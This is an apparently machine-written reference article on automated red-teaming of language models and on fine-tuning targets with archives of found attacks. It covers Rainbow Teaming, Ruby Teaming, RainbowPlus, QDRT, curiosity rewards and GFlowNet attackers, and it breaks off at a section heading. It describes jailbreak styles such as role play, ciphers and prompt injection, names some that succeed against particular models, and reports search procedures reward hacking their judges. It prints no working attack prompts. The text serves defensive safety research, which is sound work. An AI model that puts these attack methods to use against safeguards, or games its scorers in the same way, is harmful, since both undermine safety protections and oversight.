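# Fine-tuning language models on diverse red-teaming archives: do the gains hold against held-out attacks?

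## What does training on found attacks mean, and when is a test attack held out?

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it produce harmful output, so that its developers can fix the weakness before users encounter it. Human testers did this work at first and still do much of it. Since about 2022, researchers have also automated the search by having one language model write attacks and another grade the target model's answers. Developers can then train the target model to refuse the attacks found. How well that training protects against other attacks depends on which attacks they are. Researchers call a test attack "held out" if they kept it out of the training data, but held-out tests vary widely in difficulty.

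### The cycle of attack, judgement and refusal

The target model is the language model under attack, which developers later train; many papers call it the "victim". The attacker is the model or search procedure that produces attack prompts, and the judge is the model that decides whether the target's response is harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) combined the three in a loop where a language model generates test questions, the target replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. They wanted broader coverage because hand-written tests are expensive and include only the failures that somebody thought of. They mostly suggested indirect fixes, such as removing examples from the training corpus or blocking certain phrases.

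Later work trains the target on the attacks themselves. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out the whole cycle compactly:

1. The attacker produces a prompt.
2. The target answers it.
3. The judge gives a probability that the answer is harmful.
4. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the prompt goes into a store.
5. The target, under an instruction to refuse, writes a refusal to each stored prompt.
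6. The researchers fine-tune the target on the pairs of prompt and refusal.

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Here it adjusts the target's weights to make each refusal z more probable given its paired attack prompt x, by maximising the sum of log p(z | x) over all pairs. The sum includes only prompts in the store, so if the tuned target also refuses other attacks, it has generalised from those prompts.

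The steps vary by paper. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) pairs every attack with the same stock refusal sentence. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model to write the refusals for a smaller one. The store of successful attacks is often called an archive, and in some methods it has a fixed layout with one place for each type of attack.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI runs this cycle on its production models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to hijack the agent's task. OpenAI used these attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a stage that trains the model through rewards. In this version, the target is rewarded for ignoring the planted instruction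 and finishing the user's task, and has no written refusal to copy.

In every version, the judge determines what the target learns. If it wrongly flags a harmless exchange, that exchange enters the training data. Missing an attack is worse, because the attack is never stored and the target is not trained against it.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Suppose an archive holds 20 prompts and 15 of them get a harmful answer, which is an ASR of 75%. If only 2 of the same 20 prompts get a harmful answer after fine-tuning, the ASR falls to 10%. Some papers instead report the defence rate, which is one minus the ASR, or 90% after fine-tuning in this example. Neither figure measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

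The simple fraction can be counted in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published rates count the harmful requests that an attacker eventually got answered, and give little information about how often a single attempt works. Language models answer with some randomness, so retries raise the chance of success. Against the same target, a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten has a 10% chance of success if judged on one response, about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) if one success in four responses is enough, and above 99% if one in fifty is enough. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same number of tries.

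Judge errors also distort the ASR. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected ASR equals the judge's hit rate times α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two targets that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on one target and towards misses on the other, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. Judge errors could also distort a comparison of one target before and after fine-tuning, since training changes the style of its answers and the judge may grade the new style more or less accurately than the old.

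### Why the attacks should vary

An attacker rewarded only for success gets no reward for abandoning a prompt that works, so it tends to repeat a few near-identical prompts, a failure called mode collapse. Fine-tuning on such a collection shows the target the same attack many times. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the standing problem with adversarial training on limited datasets, in which models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in the data and stay vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. Repetition also makes tests less informative, because a low ASR on a thousand copies of one idea is evidence only about that idea.

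Attacks can differ in the kind of harm requested and in how the request is made. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, call the first the risk category (such as fraud or self-harm) and the second the attack style (such as role play or slang). One risk category can be combined with many styles, so a collection of attacks may cover many styles but few risk categories, or the reverse.

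Most papers measure variety with general tools for comparing texts. Four harmless sentences can stand in for attack prompts:

- A: describe how to bake bread
- B: describe how to bake cakes
- C: explain the making of a loaf
- D: name every planet with rings

**Self-BLEU** measures word overlap between prompts. BLEU scores how many of a text's words, or short runs of words, recur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against all the others and averages the results. If we count only single words, four of the five words in A recur in B, and vice versa, so A and B score 0.8 each. C and D share no words with the other prompts, so they score 0. The average is 0.4, and a lower average means more variety. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines its diversity score as one minus self-BLEU, which would give 0.6 here. Larger sets give each prompt more references to overlap with, so *Query-Efficient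 Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compares random subsets of equal size. The measure's weakness is that it counts C as entirely new, although C is a request for much the same thing as A.

**Cosine distance between sentence embeddings** is an attempt to measure how much sentences differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but suppose these have only two, with A, B and C at (1, 0) and D at (0, 1). Three of the six pairs have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the average is 0.5, and the paraphrase no longer counts as new.

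Distance in meaning may not capture the differences that developers care about. Yun and colleagues warn that prompts can be far apart in meaning but still concentrate on a few kinds of harm. They add a "categorical distance", which is 0 if two prompts are labelled with the same risk category and 1 if they are not.

**The number of distinct clusters** is the number of groups of similar successful attacks. Kwon and colleagues form the groups with a greedy procedure. Such a procedure usually goes through the prompts one at a time, adding each to an existing group if it is similar enough and otherwise starting a new group. With the vectors above, A, B and C form one group and D forms another, so the count is 2. If D failed to draw a harmful answer, it would be excluded and the count would be 1.

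Counting groups of similar prompts captures breadth that average distance can miss. Two unrelated prompts and a hundred mutually unrelated prompts have the same average distance, but the counts are 2 and 100. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that a small set of dissimilar prompts is diverse but may still leave most of the effective attacks undiscovered. Counts from different papers are hard to compare, because a stricter similarity threshold splits groups and raises the count, and drawing more prompts can raise it too. Kwon and colleagues draw 1,024 prompts from each method and set the threshold at 0.7.

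### What "held out" can mean

Wallace and colleagues apply the label "held out" to several tests of GPT-5.6. They train on the weaker half of a pool of GPT-Red's attacks and test on the stronger half. They keep whole datasets out of training, along with one entire domain, software work by agents. They run GPT-Red afresh against each finished model. They also replay attacks that people wrote for a 2025 prompt-injection challenge. Good performance would mean something different on each test.

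The grid below is this reference's own ordering of such tests, not a standard one. Its rows show how far the test attacks are from the training attacks in terms of search space, which is the set of all attacks a given search could produce with its features, attacker, starting prompts and format. Its columns separate replayed tests from re-optimised ones. A replayed test reruns attacks made before the fine-tuning, unchanged. In a re-optimised test, the attacker runs a new search against the fine-tuned target. The examples use a hypothetical target tuned on archives of single-message English prompts.

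| Source of the test attacks | Replayed | Re-optimised |
|---|---|---|
| The same search | Run the search fifteen times, train on twelve of the archives, test on the prompts in the other three | Run the same search from the beginning against the tuned target |
| A different search that produces the same kind of prompt | Test with single-message prompts that another attacker collected from the old target | Let that other attacker search against the tuned target |
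| An attack style outside the search space | Test with stored conversations that build up to the harmful request over several messages | Let a multi-message attacker choose each message in light of the tuned target's last reply |

Samvelyan and colleagues ran both tests in the top row, using the split of twelve and three archives. Cross-attack tests, in which researchers fine-tune a target model on one method's attacks and test it on another's, belong in the middle row.

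Moving from the left column to the right removes a hidden advantage of the defender. The prompts in an archive are there because they worked on the old target, and they are no longer fitted to the tuned one. Suppose a search space contains 1,000 effective prompts, the search found 100 of them, and fine-tuning blocks those 100 and 800 others. The replayed ASR on the archive is then zero, but a fresh search still has 100 prompts left to find. If each try has a 1% chance of hitting one of these, 400 independent tries will hit at least one with a probability of about 98%, and an attacker that learns from partial successes will need fewer.

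The test attacks in each successive row resemble the training attacks less. Two runs of one search share an attacker model, a list of styles and often some phrasing, so the target can do well on the second run by recognising the phrasing. Attacks from a different search lack that phrasing but keep the format, a single message in ordinary language. Attacks from outside the search space may change the format too. The target then has to recognise the harmful purpose in a form that never appeared in its training pairs, and it could pass every test in the upper rows without having learnt to do this.

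The grid orders tests along one axis at a time, so it can't be used to decide in general whether a fresh run of the same search is harder than a replay of unfamiliar conversations. It also doesn't separate attacks by strength. The weaker and stronger attacks that Wallace and colleagues distinguish differ in difficulty, but both belong in the top left cell. A weak attack from the bottom row may have failed against the target even before fine-tuning, so its failure afterwards would not be evidence of protection. Each result should therefore be reported with the ASR of the same attack method on the untuned target, and a re-optimised result should also include the number of tries the attacker had.

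How far down the rows, and how far into the right-hand column, does fine-tuning on a varied archive still lower the attack success rate? Where it does, does the target still answer harmless requests?

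## How does a quality-diversity search fill an archive?

Fine-tuning on an archive can train a target only on attacks that the search found. Most quality-diversity searches for attacks adapt MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* with engineering problems such as robot design in mind. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each kind, rather than only the best overall as an ordinary optimiser does, and its user defines the kinds before the search starts.

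### MAP-Elites

The user picks a fitness measure, which scores how good a solution is, and a few features in which solutions should differ. For a robot, the fitness might be its speed, and the features its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid. The algorithm then looks for the fastest robot in every cell, such as the fastest one that is tall and light.

1. Generate some random designs and measure the height, weight and speed of each.
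2. Place each design in the cell for its height and weight. If two designs belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
3. Pick a design from the grid at random and make a randomly altered copy of it.
4. Measure the copy. If the cell it belongs in is empty or holds a slower design, put the copy there and discard any previous occupant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time or computing budget runs out.

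Suppose a tall, heavy robot moves at 5 km/h, and a random change to its design produces a short, light robot that moves at 3 km/h. An optimiser that selects only for speed would reject the new robot. MAP-Elites compares it only with the short, light robot already in the grid. If that robot moves at 2 km/h, the new design replaces it.

The new design can then become a parent, and its altered copies may land in cells that would have been hard to reach from the tall, heavy robot. Solutions in one cell therefore act as stepping stones to others. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

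It is hard to tell whether a cell is empty because no robot of that height and weight can exist or because the search missed it. The grid is also a coarse summary of the search space, because many designs share a height and weight but each cell keeps only one.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues fill the archive with attack prompts instead of robots. One axis of their grid has ten risk categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, incitement to discrimination, fraud and scams, cybercrime, and terrorism. The other has ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. This gives 100 cells with one prompt in each. A language model writes the initial prompts from scratch, and each later prompt is a rewritten version of one in the archive.

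Each iteration starts with two random draws. The first picks the parent, which is the prompt to rewrite, with equal probability from all prompts in the archive. The second picks the cell that the new prompt will compete for. MAP-Elites finds the cell by measuring the finished solution, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues choose it before the new prompt exists. They therefore don't need a classifier, which might make mistakes, to sort prompts into cells, and choosing cells at random prevents the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories.

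Choosing the destination in advance also lets them pick cells with low fitness more often. They define a cell's fitness as the probability, according to Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, that the answer to its prompt is unsafe. The standard rule that matches this description chooses a cell with fitness F with probability proportional to exp(−F/t). With their temperature setting of t = 0.1, this rule would choose a cell with fitness 0.2 about 1,100 times as often as one with fitness 0.9.

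Suppose the parent comes from the cell for criminal planning and role play, and the destination is the cell for fraud and misspellings. The parent prompt asks the target to play a character who is planning a crime. A language model called the mutator (here Llama 2 70B) rewrites it once for each feature, guided by a few worked examples. The first rewrite turns the crime into a scam. The second misspells the words that would reveal the scam and may keep some of the role play.

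The search then compares the new prompt with its parent using BLEU, the measure of word overlap that underlies self-BLEU. If the score is 0.6 or higher, the search discards the new prompt as too close a copy, which happens to about 24% of rewritten prompts. Otherwise, the target answers the new prompt.

A judge, also Llama 2 70B, now compares the answer to the new prompt with the stored answer to the prompt that occupies the destination cell. It picks the more harmful answer without seeing either prompt. Language models can favour whichever text comes first, so the judge is shown the pair in both orders, and the majority over several votes decides. For example, if the stored answer was a refusal with some general remarks about scams and the new answer explains how to run one, the new prompt takes over the cell. The parent keeps its own cell either way.

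Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a variant in which Llama Guard's score, instead of a pairwise judge, decides which prompt stays, as fitness does in MAP-Elites. The final archive then contained more successful attacks according to Llama Guard but fewer according to GPT-4, which had no role in the search. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a search exploits the scorer's errors instead of achieving what the score should measure. The archive also almost stopped changing once the scores approached their maximum of 1, a limit that a pairwise judge doesn't have, because new prompts could no longer score higher than the ones already there.

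One iteration takes two mutator calls, one target call and four judge calls, and each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore generates at least 32,000 candidates for the archive's 100 places.

### What the search found

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, as graded by GPT-4, and the result was similar for Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The attack success rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. It was 90% or more for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat, so size alone gave little protection. These models were released in 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date. They also cover only the prompts that survived selection, and the success rate among all 32,000 or more candidates could be far lower.

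In a sample of 100 prompt-answer pairs from several archives, GPT-4 labeled 66 as successful attacks, Llama Guard labeled 77, and four of the researchers labeled 70 on average.

An archive's contents also depend on the target model. With four tries per prompt and Llama Guard as the grader, attacks found against Llama 2-chat 7B had an ASR of 57% on Llama 3-Instruct 8B, while attacks found against Mistral 7B had an ASR of only 1% on Llama 2-chat. An archive collected from an easily attacked model may therefore consist mostly of prompts that a safer target already refuses.

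To test whether stepping stones help, Samvelyan and colleagues ran two reduced versions of the search against Llama 2-chat 7B. One wrote every new prompt from scratch instead of rewriting one from the archive. The other rewrote prompts only within their own cells, so a role-play attack about crime could never become a misspelled attack about fraud. The full search reached a higher ASR than either. They also compared the full search with the from-scratch version on a harmless task, finding trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The full search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for the from-scratch version, and its questions were more varied, with a lower self-BLEU (0.50 compared with 0.60).

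The test of the similarity filter is more revealing about archives as training data:

| Version of the search | ASR (GPT-4) | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search succeeds in nearly every cell, but largely by putting versions of the same prompt in many of them. It can do this because the categories overlap. A single prompt might plausibly count as both criminal planning and fraud, or as both slang and an uncommon dialect. Text compression also shows that the unfiltered archive is much more repetitive, since it shrinks to about a sixth of its size, while the filtered one shrinks to about a third.

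The filter lowers ASR by seven points but greatly increases variety, so an unfiltered archive would look better if ASR were the only measure. The result also shows that 100 differently labelled cells may not hold 100 different attacks. The filter only partly prevents this, because it compares each prompt only with its parent. Similar prompts from different parents can still enter the archive, and BLEU misses paraphrases.

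### What the grid, the mutator and the format exclude

Samvelyan and colleagues in principle search all possible prompts, but their search can reach far fewer, and their list of styles gives a first idea of its limits. Five styles change the wording of a request: slang, technical terms, misspellings, word play and uncommon dialects. The other five change the pretext: role play, authority manipulation (the user pretends to be someone in charge), emotional manipulation, hypotheticals and historical scenarios.

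No cell requires a request in cipher or another language, a long series of invented examples before the real request, or a string of apparently meaningless characters that an optimiser chose to disrupt the target's refusal. Samvelyan and colleagues deliberately exclude such strings because attacks in ordinary language are easier to interpret and harder to detect.

A prompt that uses an unlisted trick could still enter the archive by accident, since nothing in the loop checks that a prompt has the style of its cell. But the search doesn't aim for unlisted tricks, and it will replace the prompt as soon as a more harmful one reaches the same cell.

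Each category in the grid is also broad. The cell for cybercrime and slang holds one prompt, whatever the crime, so the search can choose the requests that most easily succeed against the target. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search with a fixed list of 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and generated 1,000 prompts. Even with four tries each, only 66 succeeded according to Llama Guard, and 8 according to the benchmark's own classifier. An archive can therefore have a 92% ASR even when the success rate on any particular request is low.

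The mutator also limits which attacks the search can find. It writes fluent text of at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which rules out attacks that fill a long context with examples. Within the grid, a weaker mutator finds fewer successful attacks. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) re-ran Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2-chat 7B in *Ruby Teaming*, using a mutator a tenth of the original size, and reached an ASR of 54%. They attribute the shortfall from the original result mainly to the smaller mutator, although their starting prompts, risk categories and grading model differed too.

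In this format, the target receives one message and gives one answer, so an attacker can't build up to a request over several messages, respond to a partial refusal, or plant a prompt injection in a document. To include these attacks, researchers would have to change how the search interacts with the target, because adding rows to the grid would not be enough.

### Wider searches and fuller grids

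Some changes to the method make room for new kinds of attack, while others find more or stronger attacks of the existing kinds. Ruby Teaming, by Toh and colleagues, takes the second approach. It gives each cell a memory of its last three successful prompts, each with a written critique of how well it drew out the intended harm. The mutator reads this memory when it rewrites a prompt for that cell. Toh and colleagues call the memory a third dimension of the archive, but it creates no cells for new kinds of attack, so it isn't a feature in the MAP-Elites sense. Ruby Teaming uses the ten attack styles from Rainbow Teaming and 11 risk categories from a standard taxonomy.

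Ruby Teaming's memory raised the ASR on Llama 2-chat 7B from 54% to 74%. For specialised advice (such as unqualified medical or legal guidance), the re-run of Rainbow Teaming had no successes, while Ruby Teaming succeeded with 70% of its prompts. Both searches had the same target, so the re-run found nothing because its search failed, not because the model was robust. Neither search succeeded for child sexual exploitation, which could mean either that both searches failed or that the model is robust in that category. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with two remembered prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four, so more memory did not always help.

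*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) drops the rule of one prompt per cell. The search scores each answer with a safety classifier, adds every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6, and removes nothing. Against Ministral-8B it collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The abstract reports this count together with an ASR of 95.55%, against 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, but the 95.55% comes from a reduced archive with only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. The full archive had an ASR of 87.39% on the same starting data. The diversity score of 0.84, equal to Rainbow Teaming's, also comes from the reduced archive, so it doesn't measure how much the full archive's prompts differ from one another.

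Two further details make the comparison less clear. The Rainbow Teaming baseline used a small mutator with 3 billion parameters, and scoring brings back the risk of reward hacking that Samvelyan and colleagues found. Dang and colleagues guided the search with one version of Llama Guard 3 and measured the ASR with a larger one, so some of the gain may consist of prompts whose answers both versions wrongly flag.

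The advantage was also smaller against newer commercial models. RainbowPlus succeeded on 29.0% of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench against GPT-4o Mini and 6.0% against GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method that refines its strategies in a warm-up phase, reached 26.8% and 20.5%. RainbowPlus puts more prompts in each existing cell but doesn't add new kinds of attack. Dang and colleagues list having to write the categories and styles by hand as a limitation.

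In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT; 2025, revised 2026), Wang and colleagues use the grid to train attackers. They divide 11 attack styles among four copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and train each copy by reinforcement learning to write attacks for its share of the grid. The reward is the product of three probabilities: that the answer is harmful, that the harm belongs to the requested risk category, and that the prompt has the requested style. A prompt with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.36. An attack that draws a very harmful answer but has the wrong style therefore gets a low reward, so the attacker can't get high rewards for every cell by repeating one kind of attack.

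Every 400 training steps, Wang and colleagues reassign the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most often. They store past attacks in a buffer with one section for each cell of the grid, and the attackers train partly on examples from it. When a section is full, a new prompt can replace only the least harmful one there, so successful role-play attacks can't displace rarer styles. Once trained, the attackers can write new prompts on demand, whereas a Rainbow Teaming run ends with a fixed set.

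On a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles, QDRT filled between 96% and 98% of the cells, depending on the target. Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% of the same grid, and Ruby Teaming filled 54% to 82%. Part of this gap probably comes from labelling. In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues file a prompt under the cell that the mutator aimed for, while in QDRT, Wang and colleagues use other models to decide which cell it belongs in. When classified this way, many of the older methods' prompts may have fallen outside their intended cells.

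Coverage counts a cell as filled even if its prompt rarely works. Wang and colleagues therefore also add up the harm scores of all stored prompts, which gives 93.9 for the target Gemma-2-9B, an average of 0.62 out of 1 across the roughly 151 filled cells. When they had an independent model relabel the attack styles, the totals for QDRT fell by 2% to 10% but stayed above those of the other trained attackers in the comparison. They kept the original harm scores in this check, so it tests only the style labels, not the judgement of harm.

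QDRT's main improvement is that it fills the grid better, though it also widens the list of attacks slightly. Its risk categories include privacy, defamation and elections, which have no category of their own in Rainbow Teaming. The only new attack style is an undisguised request. The format is narrower than before because the attackers' instructions require a one-line question without special characters. Wang and colleagues leave multi-message attacks and tests with other lists of styles to future work.

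*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) adds a kind of attack that Rainbow Teaming has no cell for. The search combines six strategies, such as role play and hypothetical framing, with six ways of encoding the text, including ciphers and character substitutions, and sorts the results into six ranges of length. It assembles prompts from templates, so it doesn't need a language model to mutate them. Across all targets, it filled 36 of the 216 cells.

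Encoding worked best with a pretext. Against GPT-4o-mini, a hypothetical scenario in cipher scored 0.8 out of 1, while encoding without a pretext mostly drew ambiguous replies, which score 0.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous replies to the best attacks of every strategy. A MAP-Elites search makes little progress against such a target, because a new prompt replaces the one already in its cell only if it scores higher.

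Mitra searches a wider space but drops the risk categories and uses one placeholder request throughout, which asks for something harmful without saying what. The judge only looks for phrases typical of refusals, and Mitra estimates from a sample of 50 answers that it misclassifies about 12%. A high score therefore means that the target appeared to comply, but its answer may contain nothing dangerous. The search is also small, with 30 prompts in each of 30 generations for most targets. One strategy imitates a conversation over several messages within a single prompt, so the search is still limited to single-message attacks. A target fine-tuned on this archive would see many ways of disguising one request that names no specific harm.

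## How do curiosity rewards and proportional sampling find varied attacks?

Quality-diversity searches get their variety from a list of risk categories and attack styles that people wrote in advance. Other methods use no such list. Instead, they train the attacker by reinforcement learning and change the reward so that the attacker keeps producing new kinds of attack.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

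Perez and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. If R(y) is the judge's harm score for the target's answer y to a prompt x, usually between 0 and 1, training adjusts the attacker's weights to maximise the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the attacker's current probability distribution over prompts, and π_ref is the distribution of the language model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It grows when the attacker often writes prompts that are unlikely under the original model, such as gibberish, and β sets how heavily the attacker is penalized for this.

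Suppose only two attacks exist, A with a harm score of 0.9 and B with 0.6. Without the penalty, an attacker that writes A with probability p gets an average reward of 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. This objective therefore leads to the simplest form of mode collapse, in which the best attacker never writes B even though B exposes a real weakness in the target.

The penalty softens the result by making the optimal probability of each prompt proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(R/β). If A and B are equally natural, the attacker should write them in a ratio of 57 to 43 at β = 1, and 95 to 5 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the value Hong and colleagues use, B practically disappears. A heavier penalty preserves variety but also keeps the attacker close to a model that wasn't trained to attack. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β and found none that gave both varied and effective prompts.

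Training can also collapse before it gets near the best distribution, because the attacker learns only from prompts it writes. If the attacker finds B early, training makes B more likely and everything else less likely, so it may never find A.

Perez and colleagues saw this collapse when they attacked a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Before training, the attacker's questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the weakest of three penalties raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". Asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well, so the attacker kept repeating it. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human testers.

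### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues add three terms to the objective, so that the attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ₁ · log π(x) + λ₂ · B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ₃ · B_cos(x)

The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus. It is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write, so it rewards randomness. But it doesn't depend on which prompts the attacker has already written, so an attacker that picks at random from the same ten prompts keeps receiving it.

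The two B terms reward novelty, so they depend on the attacker's earlier prompts. B_SelfBLEU is the negative of the word overlap between the new prompt and all the prompts the attacker has written since training began. B_cos is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between the new prompt's embedding and the embeddings of those earlier prompts. The method is called curiosity-driven because it borrows from reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where a "curiosity" reward encourages an agent to seek situations it hasn't encountered.

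These rewards fall when an attack is repeated. With only the word-overlap term, at a weight of 1, the reward is the harm score minus the overlap. Suppose attacks A and B have harm scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and each starts with an overlap of 0.1. A's reward is then 0.8 and B's is 0.5. Once the attacker has written A, an exact repeat has an overlap of 1 and a reward of −0.1, so B now has the higher reward. After the attacker has written B too, repeating either attack gives a negative reward, so it has to find a different one.

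When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but did not increase variety in wording. The novelty rewards increased both, and all three terms together gave the most variety. The weights on these terms need to be set carefully, because an attacker can also earn novelty rewards by writing harmless prompts that nobody has tried.

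The targets were mostly weak models, even for their time, and included versions of GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 2-chat 7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Against Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the curiosity method found around 50,000 different prompts with harm scores above 0.9, compared with about 500 for the other trained attackers. Prompts counted as different if their text was not identical. Hong and colleagues did not fine-tune any target on the prompts they found, so their results don't show whether doing so would protect a model.

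Against Llama 2-chat, the attacker seems to have found errors in the judge more than weaknesses in the target. The search found 196 prompts whose answers the judge classified as toxic, while 16 people who tried for five minutes each found none. But in the published examples, the prompts are mostly odd, harmless questions, and the answers are polite and confused. In one, the target explains that cats can't be friends with humans, and the judge assigned this answer a 99% probability of being toxic.

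Other groups have since got much less variety from curiosity rewards. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a curiosity-trained attacker produced no prompt with a harm score above 0.2 against Llama 2-chat 7B and Gemma-2b-it. Kwon and colleagues tested another curiosity-trained attacker and counted only four groups of similar successful attacks. Both groups were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as well.

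The evaluations also cover different prompts. Hong and colleagues evaluate every prompt written during training, whereas the later comparisons use samples from the finished attacker. An attacker that moves from one attack to the next can produce varied prompts over a whole run and still be repetitive at any given moment. For fine-tuning, it would then make sense to keep prompts from the whole run, as an archive does.

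### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximise the average reward. They use generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which researchers introduced in 2021 and have since applied to problems such as designing biological sequences, where many good candidates are more useful than a single best one.

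The reward for a prompt is

R(x) = s(x)^(1/t) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where s(x) is the judge's harm score, averaged over several answers from the target, and π_ref(x) is the probability of the prompt under the original language model, which measures how natural it is. The temperatures t and γ control how sharply the reward separates good prompts from mediocre ones.

Lowering t makes the attacker favor the higher-scoring attack more strongly. If the two toy attacks are equally natural, the rewards at t = 1 are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so the attacker should write A 60% of the time and B 40%. At t = 0.1, the scores are raised to the tenth power, so A's reward is about 58 times B's and the split becomes 98 to 2.

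That seems to favour a high temperature, but most prompts fail. Suppose there are also 10,000 equally natural prompts with a harm score of 0.01 each:

| Temperature t | Share of prompts that are A or B | Split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 60 to 40 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69 to 31 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 98 to 2 |

At t = 1, each failing prompt has a tiny reward, but their combined reward is larger than that of the two prompts that work. At t = 0.1, the failing prompts disappear from the samples, along with most of the variety. The best value of t depends on how many prompts fail, which nobody knows beforehand and which changes with the target.

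The weight on naturalness also has to be balanced. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical requests with harm scores close to the maximum. The shortest has a log-probability of −26 under the original model, and the two longer ones have −83 and −88. With γ = 1, as in their experiments, an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would write the shortest request more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

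To train the attacker, they minimise the trajectory-balance loss for each prompt:

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. When the loss is zero for every prompt, π(x) equals R(x)/Z, so the attacker samples each prompt in exact proportion to its reward. In the toy case with only A and B at t = 1, Z is 1.5. If the attacker writes A 90% of the time, the expression in brackets is +0.41 for A and −1.39 for B, so training makes A less likely and B more likely. When the attacker writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, the expression is zero for both and training stops. For real prompts nobody can add up all the rewards, so training has to learn an estimate of Z along with the attacker's weights.

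Lee and colleagues note that for text, GFlowNets are mathematically equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. The formula for the penalised objective supports this, since it also gives every prompt a share that depends on its reward. In practice, the attacker learns differently. The trajectory-balance loss applies to any prompt, including those written by earlier versions of the attacker, so Lee and colleagues take about half of the training examples from a store of past prompts. A successful prompt from early in the run can therefore keep influencing the attacker after it has started writing different ones. Lee and colleagues also vary the randomness of the attacker's sampling as it explores.

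This wasn't enough against safety-trained targets. On Gemma-2b-it, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded with only 12% of its prompts, probably because so few prompts earned any useful reward. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They collect the prompts from the first stage that have a harm score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100, go back to the original attacker, and train it to imitate the collection. Every prompt in the collection has the same weight, so an attack that scores 0.75 counts as much as one that scores 0.9. (Attack B, at 0.6, would be left out.)

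This second stage raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it to 85%. It took about two hours, compared with nearly two days for the first. It also made the choice of t much less important. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with 11 temperatures, the GFlowNet alone lost either variety or effectiveness, while the retrained attacker kept a good balance between the two.

Variety also helped the attacks work on other models. An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it by repeating nearly the same prompt, which failed completely on nine of ten other models. The prompts from the two-stage method succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on those ten models. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a target model on their attacks and found that it resisted other trained attackers better.

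### What Stable-GFlowNet changes

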